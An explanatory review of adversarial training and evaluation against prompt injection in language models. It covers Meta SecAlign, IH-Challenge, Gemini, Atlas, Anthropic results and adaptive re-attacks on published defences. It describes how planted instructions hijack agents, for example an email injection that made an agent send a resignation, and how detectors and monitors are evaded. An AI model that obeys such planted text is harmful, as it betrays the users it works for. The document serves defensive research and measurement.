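Training against jailbreaks teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is the wrong response to a prompt injection, because the user has asked for something legitimate and usually needs what the document contains. Suppose a researcher asks a literature assistant for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, and the author has hidden an instruction in the paper to write only praise. The assistant should ignore the instruction and describe the paper accurately, including its weaknesses. If it refused, the researcher would get no summary, and anyone could stop the assistant from describing a paper by planting one sentence in it.

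A model has to judge an instruction by its source, because the wording doesn't settle whether the model should obey it. An instruction planted in a paper would be a legitimate request if the researcher had typed it. Papers also contain many harmless instructions, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol, which the model has to report without trying to carry out. Training the model to recognise harmful content doesn't help much, since praising a paper or forwarding an email is not harmful in itself. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a perfectly safe model could therefore follow injected instructions.

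A model that outputs nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to count how many user tasks a model completes during an attack.

### Meta SecAlign: ranking two answers

In *META SECALIGN*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Their example of the problem is a paper-reviewing assistant, and they note that dozens of preprints have contained such hidden instructions.

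A chat model receives a conversation as one string of text, in which special markers show where each message starts and who sent it. Chen and colleagues added a message type for untrusted input. In the literature assistant, the researcher's question would go in the user message and the paper in the input message. A filter deletes any markers from the paper, since an author could otherwise fake the end of the input message and start a new user message. The filter repeats until it finds no more markers, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side of it into a new one.

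The training data come from a public set of ordinary instructions, some of which have a text to work on. To make a training example, a program takes one of these and plants an instruction from a different example in its text. The original, undefended model then writes two answers, one to the user's request with the clean text and one to the planted instruction alone:

| Part of the example | Content |
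|---|---|
| User's request | Give a recipe for the named dish |
| Untrusted input | "Omelette", plus a question about the origins of yoga |
| Preferred answer | A recipe for an omelette |
| Rejected answer | An account of the origins of yoga |

Chen and colleagues made 19,157 such examples and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that teaches a model to favour one answer over another. If x is the injected input, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss is:

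$$\mathcal{L}=\ln\left(1+e^{-\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]}\right),\qquad g(y)=\ln P_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$$

The original model has weights θ₀ and the model in training has weights θ, so g(y) is the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of answer y. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how quickly the loss responds to these changes. At the start, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 20 and leaves that of the preferred answer unchanged, the difference in the square brackets is 20, β times that is 2, and the loss is 0.127. For a 100-token answer, a drop of 20 makes each token only about 18% less likely on average.

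Unlike the away term in continuous adversarial training, this loss levels off near zero, so making an already unlikely answer even less likely barely reduces it. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. It would also be 0.127 if the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30, so a low loss does not guarantee that the model has become more likely to give the preferred answer.

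#### Two faults in the earlier version

Chen and colleagues' method, SecAlign++, corrects two faults in an earlier method, SecAlign. One fault was that SecAlign always planted the instruction at the end of the text, so models learned to ignore the last sentence of the last message. In one test, the user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. This request was the last instruction in the prompt, so the model ignored it and returned nothing. Jia and Liang's reading-comprehension model had learned a similar shortcut.

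Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the text. On AgentDojo, the benchmark He and colleagues used, the 70-billion-parameter model then completed 84.5% of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 15.5% when every instruction came at the end. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 1.9%, but the earlier model's 0% was partly the result of it doing very little.

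SecAlign's other fault was that it trained on answers an outdated model had written for the public dataset, which lowered the quality of the trained model's own writing. Better answers from a different model did not solve the problem. When the model trained on answers from GPT-5, planted instructions succeeded on 40.4% of the requests in the SEP benchmark, compared with 6.4% when it trained on its own answers. The attacker had six prepared wordings for each request. Chen and colleagues think that unfamiliar answers shift the training toward changing the model's style and away from teaching it which instruction to follow.

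#### Security and ordinary performance

Training the larger model took seven hours on eight H200 processors. The table gives attack success rates before and after. All these attacks used wordings prepared in advance, and an attack with several wordings counted as successful if any of them worked:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AlpacaFarm | 208 requests, 6 wordings each | 95.7% | 0.5% |
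| SEP | About 9,100 requests, 6 wordings each | 99.7% | 6.4% |
| TaskTracker | About 31,000 requests, 1 attempt each | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 55 requests, 1 attempt each | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo | 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks, 1 attempt each | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| WASP (web browsing) | 84 cases, 1 attempt each | 2.4% | 0% |

The training data contained no agent tasks, so the improvement on AgentDojo shows that what the model learned carried over to a new setting. In these tests, for both models, a program repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, so the difference between them comes from training.

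Ordinary performance barely changed on most tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.3% to 85.9%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 50% to 48%. The share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed rose from 59.8% to 84.5%, which Chen and colleagues can't explain. The same training slightly lowered that share for a Qwen and a Llama 4 model, so developers can't count on such a gain.

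The defence was much weaker against an attacker with the model's weights. When GCG optimised a string of tokens for each AlpacaFarm request, the attack succeeded on 47.3% of requests against the 70-billion-parameter model and 20.7% against the smaller one. Chen and colleagues accept that strong adaptive attacks still defeat their models. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train attackers that defeated the models without the weights.

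The training examples also differ from the hidden instruction in the literature assistant's paper. A recipe and an account of yoga have nothing in common, so the model can easily tell which answer to prefer, but a review containing only praise still looks like an answer to the researcher's question. Most of the benchmarks check for a particular word or action and would not detect an overly favourable summary. A developer could build examples closer to this case by asking the original model for a balanced review, then openly asking it for a purely positive one and using that as the rejected answer.

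### IH-Challenge: rewards from a script

OpenAI trains its models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a fixed order of priority among the sources of text in a conversation. System messages from the model's provider come first, followed by messages from the application's developer, then the user, then the output of tools such as a search engine. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets of permitted answers:

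$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if they overlap}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

B₀ is the set of all possible answers, and C_i is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions from source i. The assistant goes through the sources in order of priority and narrows the set with each one, unless that source's instructions would leave no answers. If the researcher asks for a paper's strengths and weaknesses and a hidden instruction in the paper asks for only praise, no answer can satisfy both, so the assistant ignores the hidden instruction.

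Applied literally, the rule would allow the assistant to follow a hidden instruction to mention the author's other papers, because that instruction does not conflict with the researcher's request. Meta SecAlign's policy of ignoring every instruction in untrusted text is stricter and suits a literature assistant better.

#### How the training works

As with GPT-Red, a language model that grades answers can make mistakes. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a system message told the model to classify the sentiment of a text with one of three lower-case words, and the attacker's message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lower case, but the grader marked the attack as successful. Rewards like this would teach the model to obey the attacker.

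Guo and colleagues therefore used only tasks that a short Python script can grade. A high-priority message might tell the model to keep a PIN secret, write valid JSON (a structured data format) or include a certain word. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a wrong answer usually means the model followed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too hard.

An attacker model with no safety training and fixed weights then fills in the low-priority message. It runs the usual search loop against the current version of the defended model, using the script to judge each attempt, up to a set number of tests. The defended model answers the final message several times, the script scores each answer, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The attacks therefore change during training and get harder as the defended model improves.

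This arrangement also avoids the label-preservation problem that affects edits to medical text. The script checks only whether the response follows the high-priority instruction, which the attacker cannot change, so the attacker's text cannot change the correct grade.

#### Avoiding a reward for refusal

A model that guards a PIN can get full marks by refusing everything. Some tasks prevent this by requiring the answer to contain a particular word or follow a strict format. Guo and colleagues added another group of tasks in which the request is harmless but looks forbidden. For example, the model has a secret PIN, and the user wants a made-up one for testing software. The attacker model rewrites the request to sound as suspicious as possible without changing its meaning, and a refusal counts as a failure.

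Leaving out these tasks made the model look slightly more secure, raising its average score for resisting conflicting instructions from 94.1% to 95.7%. A developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the worse model. Without the tasks, the model's score on over-refusal tests fell from 95% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

#### Results

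Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, in this way. Its average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal benchmark of prompt injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Both benchmarks use the same attacks on every model. Robustness in conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

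They also paid 127 people to attack the models on the training tasks and offered a bounty for success, usually $510 to share among everyone who broke the same combination of model and task type. The attackers could revise each attempt after seeing the reply:

| Model | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
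| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each answer for violations. This comparison separates the effect of training from the effect of the monitor, and most of the improvement came from training. The comparison does not count the good answers that the monitor would have blocked by mistake. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate kept rising during training, though more slowly when the monitor was on.

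The trained model did as well as the original on science and mathematics questions. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users like its style fell from 46% to 40%. Guo and colleagues call these losses slight, but the losses could matter in a system that writes summaries for people.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) combines features of the two methods. It starts with two conflicting instructions for processing a text, runs a Python program for each to produce an answer, and uses the two answers as a preference pair. The answers are as reliable as the programs, but the method only works for instructions that a program can carry out, so it can't be used for reviewing a paper.

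### Google's results for Gemini

Google used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private data. They then generated thousands of planted instructions that made the model leak the data. To produce safe answers, they gave the model an explicit warning about private data and kept the answers that completed the user's task and ignored the attack. Like Chen and colleagues, they preferred answers close to the model's normal style, to limit damage to its ordinary performance. They trained the model to imitate these answers and also used reinforcement learning.

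To test the result, they tried to make the model send a user's passport number to an attacker. TAP needs only the model's replies. Actor-Critic uses the probability of the harmful action to guide one model's rewrites with advice from another. Beam Search uses the same probability but adds random tokens. Each figure is the success rate of the best planted text on conversations that the attacker had not seen, with the number of queries needed to find it:

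| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0, undefended | Gemini 2.5, trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% (2,700 queries) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

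The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, mostly because Beam Search succeeded less often. Attacks in ordinary language remained effective, as rewording did against models trained on shifted embeddings. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool, and TAP's success rate hardly changed on the calendar tool. This suggests that some of the protection was specific to the tools in the training data.

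The model appeared much more robust when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with planted text optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used five tools that were not in the training data. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks.

In the calendar test, a simple warning protected the model better than training did. A one-sentence instruction not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. But the warning could also stop a user from sharing private data on purpose, and it would not prevent a slanted summary of a paper.

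These figures do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, since Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with a copy that had not been adversarially trained would show how much the training contributed. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in undefended Llama models, where versions that followed instructions better were also easier to hijack. The figures also exclude the further safeguards that Google adds to the public product.

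### OpenAI's account of Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update to the agent in the Atlas browser, made after OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. In one example, the attacker planted an instruction in an email. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

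OpenAI does not report attack success rates from before or after the update, or the number of attempts. It strengthened other safeguards at the same time, including monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context, and does not separate their effect from that of training. The account is therefore evidence that a large developer uses adversarial training in a public product, but it does not show how well the training works. OpenAI says prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check its requests for confirmation.

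### Injection results in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, gives injection results with and without external safeguards. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the results are for models with extended thinking switched on:

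| Setting and attempts | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, 200 per scenario | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use, 200 per scenario | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, 10 per scenario | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its attempts, carried out the attacks in the coding and computer use tests. For the coding test, it had trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. Professional attackers wrote the browser attacks. As a safeguard in coding and computer use, probes looked for planted instructions in tool results. In the browser, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

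The two ways of counting give very different impressions. Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts in the coding test, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

$$P=1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 0.56% and k at 200, P is about 67%, so attacks should succeed in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. They succeeded in only 13, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios that were unusually easy to attack. Developers need to know which scenarios these are, and they can't learn that from the average rate.

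Robustness also varied between settings. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test but 29.7% in the browser. A low rate in a coding test is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will resist attacks when it reads web pages or papers.

Unlike OpenAI's account of Atlas, the table separates the effect of the safeguards from the robustness of the model. It does not show how much of that robustness comes from adversarial training, because Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also differ in other ways.

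Anthropic also compared models from several developers on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The benchmark builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised with several AI companies and government institutes. It uses a fixed set of attacks, selected because they worked on several models. The probability of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, it was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without external safeguards, while the others may have had some.

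GPT-5.5 scored 20.8% within 15 attempts, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 may have learned little from those attacks about the kinds people used in the competition.

The number of attempts matters just as much for older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. The tests differ, so these figures do not measure progress from one model to the next.

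Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real attacks, because an outsider rarely knows the details of the target system and repeated attempts risk detection. This argument is reasonable for a hospital's private system but applies less well to a literature assistant built on a public model, since an author can test a hidden instruction privately on the same model before publishing the paper. Shi and colleagues estimate that finding a highly effective planted instruction for the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

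## Measuring the gain in robustness

Developers measure the gain from adversarial training by comparing the success rates of attacks on a model before and after training. Weak attacks make almost any defence look strong, so how developers run the test matters as much as the result. A sound test has six steps, and skipping any of them leads to a particular wrong conclusion.

### The evaluation procedure

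#### 1. Hold out whole kinds of attack

Developers should keep some kinds of attack out of training and use them only for testing. If they instead split one collection of attacks at random, rewordings of the same trick end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then pass by recognising the trick, and the developers will wrongly conclude that it resists manipulation in general. For the assistant that screens papers, they could train on misspellings and invisible instructions, then test on fake publisher notices.

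The held-out attacks also have to differ from the training attacks in relevant ways. Continuous adversarial training, for example, worked well against suffixes not used in training but barely helped Mistral-7B against reworded requests.

#### 2. Regenerate the attacks against the trained model

An attack made for the original model may fail on the trained model while a slightly different one still works, so reusing old attacks can make the gain in robustness look larger than it is. Measuring the gain therefore requires *adaptive attacks*, which are designed or optimised against the trained model itself.

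*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error can be. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B using Meta SecAlign's method and attacked it on the SEP benchmark of planted instructions. Six wordings prepared in advance succeeded on 28.9% of requests. PISmith, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded on 94% after training against this model. It succeeded on 97.9% when the model had no defence, so the defence had achieved very little against a determined attacker.

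An adaptive attack can still be weak. Peng and colleagues also tried a simple adaptive attack that imitates the markers between messages, using similar tokens chosen for the model. It succeeded on only 5.5% of requests, fewer than the fixed wordings did. Developers should therefore report how much computation the attacker used and how many attempts it made, as well as whether the attack was adaptive.

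#### 3. Allow repeated attempts

A test that allows only one attempt per request can understate an attacker's chance of success, because most attackers can try again. By the formula applied above to Claude Opus 5, an attacker with an independent 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200.

Real attempts are not independent. As in the Opus 5 coding test, some requests are much easier to attack than others, so the formula overstates the risk. Suppose half of the requests have a 4% chance of failing at each attempt and the other half never fail. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts at each request, the attacker will have succeeded on only about 43% of them. But attackers also learn from their failures, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. Resending a prompt without revising it adds little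 if the model's settings make it give nearly the same answer each time.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report data that contradict the simple formula. They allowed an automated search up to 800 queries on each of 80 agent tasks. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks, and the successes took a median of 58 queries. If every query had an equal and independent chance of success, a search with that median would almost certainly have succeeded on every task within 800 queries, so the remaining quarter must have been much harder. Developers should therefore measure success after several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

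#### 4. Combine the attacks

An attacker who fails with one method can switch to another. The *at-least-one success rate* is the share of requests on which any of the tested attacks succeeds:

$$A_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{i,a}$$

Here n is the number of requests, and s is 1 if attack a succeeds on request i and 0 if it fails. The maximum is 1 if at least one attack succeeds on the request. In this example, a developer tests three attacks on ten requests:

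| Attack | Requests on which it succeeds | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Misspelling | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| Rewording | 3, 4 | 20% |
| Planted instruction | 5, 6 | 20% |
| At least one | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |

The combined rate is twice the highest single rate because the attacks mostly succeed on different requests. It is lower than the three rates' sum of 70% because two attacks succeed on request 3. A developer who reported only the highest rate would conclude that 70% of requests are safe, when only 40% are. In *MIXAT*'s tests of continuous adversarial training on Llama3-8B, the highest single rate was 70% and the combined rate was 82.5%.

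Adding an attack can raise the combined attack success rate but never lower it. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires testing both with the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

#### 5. Check the judge

If the judge makes mistakes, developers may credit training with a gain that did not happen or miss one that did. Let q be the true attack success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is:

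$$q_{\text{measured}}=s\,q+f\,(1-q)$$

Suppose the judge detects 90% of successful attacks (s) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes (f), and training reduces the true attack success rate from 40% to 2%. The measured rate falls from 39% to 6.7%, so a twentyfold improvement looks like a sixfold one. Judge errors matter most for well-defended models. In this example, almost three-quarters of the successes reported against the trained model are false alarms.

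*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used an automatic scorer to flag answers as harmful, then had five language models from different companies review them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five agreed. For the PAIR attack on Claude Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged answers. The success rate after this review was 7.7%, compared with the roughly 49% that the scorer alone would have given.

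The five judges also disagreed widely. Across 6,840 flagged answers, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% as harmful. Using a panel makes the result less dependent on one model's standards, but people still have to decide what the right standard is. Developers should have people label a sample of answers, including some that the judge passed as safe, because reviewing only flagged answers cannot reveal successful attacks that the judge missed.

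The sample used to check the judge's accuracy should come from the attacks themselves, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may make many more mistakes on answers to optimised attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker trained on an automatic score sometimes learned to exploit the score instead of defeating the defence. For example, it repeated a phrase many times, which made the target model more likely to echo it. They therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

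Simple checks can also fail. SEP's original test looks for a particular word in the answer. Chen and colleagues considered this reliable, but Peng and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later found that it was not. They kept the word check as a first filter, then had two language models judge each remaining answer three times, and counted an attack as successful only if all six judgments were yes.

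#### 6. Report the uncertainty

Developers who measure robustness without a margin of error can mistake chance for an effect of training. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested a defence that paraphrases each prompt before the model answers it. On Mistral-7B, the number of successful attacks rose from 10 out of 20 to 12 out of 20. This is weak evidence that the defence made the model less safe, because the 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 20 is about 27% to 73%. Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge that the difference is too small to support a strong claim.

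Larger tests reduce this kind of uncertainty. Peng and colleagues used 1,024 requests, so the interval around a 9% success rate is only about 7% to 11%. That interval accounts only for chance in the choice of requests. Each attacker in their study came from a single training run, and another run might have found a better attack. *SoK* points out that an attack can have a high success rate in one test but not in another. Developers should run the search several times and report the spread as well as the average.

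When developers test two models on the same requests, they should also compare the results request by request. If training stops attacks on eight requests and makes two others vulnerable, the net gain is six, but the two new failures may reveal a weakness that training introduced.

### Re-attacking twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from fixed attacks or from general search methods with small budgets. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work:

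- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model made five attempts per session, using the defended system's replies and a score to revise each one. It had 32 sessions for each example and updated its weights between them.
- The search attack was a genetic search in which a language model wrote eight new attempts at a time, using feedback from the target and scores from a second model. It stopped after 800 queries.
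- Gradient search, which the researchers used on only one defence, was GCG, the token search described earlier.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Seven of the defences protect an agent without changing the model's weights. The table shows attack success rates with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, on the 80 tasks from AgentDojo:

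| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text to set it apart from the user's request | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Detects planted instructions | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects planted instructions | 26% | 94% |
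| Model Armor | Detects planted instructions | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, but the search still succeeded on most tasks. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded on 76% of tasks when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and on 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

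Two other defences also failed. RPO adds an optimised safety prompt to prevent jailbreaks, but an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests. Data Sentinel uses a hidden test phrase to detect planted instructions, but the attacker avoided detection in every case and made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

#### Results for the trained defences

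The remaining three defences change the model's weights. Attacks using reinforcement learning defeated circuit breakers, which redirect hidden states, on every HarmBench request. StruQ, a forerunner of Meta SecAlign that trains models to ignore instructions in a separate data message, failed in every case tested. Most of the successful attacks on these defences were written to look like messages from a trusted part of the system.

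Meta SecAlign provides the clearest comparison, because Nasr and colleagues also attacked the Llama model it started from:

| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries for a success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Training made the model seven times as robust when measured with the fixed attack. It protected only 4% of tasks against the adaptive search, and the attacker needed about 23 more queries to succeed on the rest. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta SecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. This is fair for an attacker who can test freely, such as an author with a copy of the same open model. The extra queries could still matter in a private hospital system that detects and blocks repeated attempts.

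Nasr and colleagues stress that the trained defences they tested relied on weak attacks or on attacks prepared in advance, so these results don't show that adversarial training is useless in general. They argue that only training with newly optimised attacks at every stage gives meaningful robustness, but their evidence for this comes from image models. They did not test a language model trained this way, such as one hardened by MixAT or self-play.

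#### People and automated search

On 29 tasks that both human attackers and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every task, while the search succeeded on 69%. However, hundreds of people could try each task, and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The success rate per human submission was much less informative. On one task, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the PromptGuard detector in place, compared with 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The attackers' skill and effort could have differed between the two groups, and people who had already succeeded often kept submitting shorter versions to win a prize. The share of tasks on which anyone succeeded isn't affected by these repeat successes,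 but it rises with the number of attackers.

### Responses from the defences' developers

Some of the criticism came from Chawin Sitawarin, who co-authored StruQ and was a main contributor to *The Attacker Moves Second*. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who worked on both StruQ and Meta SecAlign, later supervised the research in *SecOPD*. In that paper, Peng and colleagues accept that models trained with existing methods remain highly vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they attribute this to the type of feedback used in training, and reject the view that developers can never rely on a model itself to be secure.

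Meta SecAlign's training compares whole answers, one good and one bad. A hijacked model often does both tasks, for example explaining biodiversity as the user asked and then adding the attacker's sentence. A single score for this answer doesn't show which words were wrong. SecOPD scores every token instead. The model in training writes an answer to the attacked input, and the original model calculates how likely each token would have been if the planted instruction were absent:

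$$A_t=\log P_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid \text{clean input})-\log P_{\theta}(z_t\mid \text{attacked input})$$

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. Training makes token z_t more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If the model in training gives a word from the attacker's sentence a probability of 50% and the original model gives it 1%, A is about −3.9. A is zero for a word that has the same probability under both models, so the useful part of the answer stays mostly unchanged.

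Peng and colleagues compared this with two methods that score whole answers. They trained a separate PISmith attacker against each model and allowed it ten attempts per request:

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | SEP, six fixed wordings | SEP, PISmith | AgentDojo, fixed attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% |
| Meta SecAlign's method | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% |
| GRPO, one reward per answer | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% |
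| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

This is a large improvement against a strong attacker, and it shows that training on simple planted instructions can protect against much stronger ones. But PISmith is only one attack method, and Peng and colleagues tested agents only against fixed attacks. In the tests of PIPETTE described earlier, genetic search still hijacked the SecOPD-trained model on 30% of tasks. SecOPD therefore probably protects agents less well than the 4.7% in the table suggests. Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may defeat it.

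Another recent defence, RETA, held up well against six adaptive attacks in its developers' own tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the most effective attack, genetic search, succeeded 7.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Successful attacks against RETA on Qwen3-4B took a median of 19 rounds of revision, compared with 11 for Meta SecAlign. Each attack defines a round differently, so these medians are only a rough measure of the attacker's effort.

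### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues at FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether language models become more robust as they get larger. If they did, developers might need less adversarial training. The researchers compared models of different sizes from the same family, which removes many other differences. Without an explicit defence, larger models were little or no harder to fool. Adversarial training helped larger models substantially more than smaller ones.

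A later version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), covered more models, tasks and attacks. Larger models still weren't consistently more robust without safety training. They learned more from each adversarial example, but needed more computation for the same gain because each example takes more computation to process. Giving the attacker more computation steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models. For every model studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did from extra adversarial training, although Howe and colleagues think larger trained models might eventually reverse this.

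Niloy and Rahaman compared seven open models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They sent each model 250 harmful prompts: 50 plain requests and 50 each of four kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play and encoded text. One judge was a language model that labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Another was a simple program that counted an answer as a success if it had at least 50 characters and contained no phrase from a list of refusals:

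| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Simple program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Some models ranked completely differently depending on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B was the least robust when the simple program judged the answers and the most robust when only fully harmful answers counted as successes. This was partly because the program recognised refusals written with straight apostrophes but missed those with curly ones, which accounted for 49 of the 102 supposed successes against Llama-3.1-8B.

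The language-model judge has problems too. It was Phi-4-14B, one of the seven models tested, and Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated it against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

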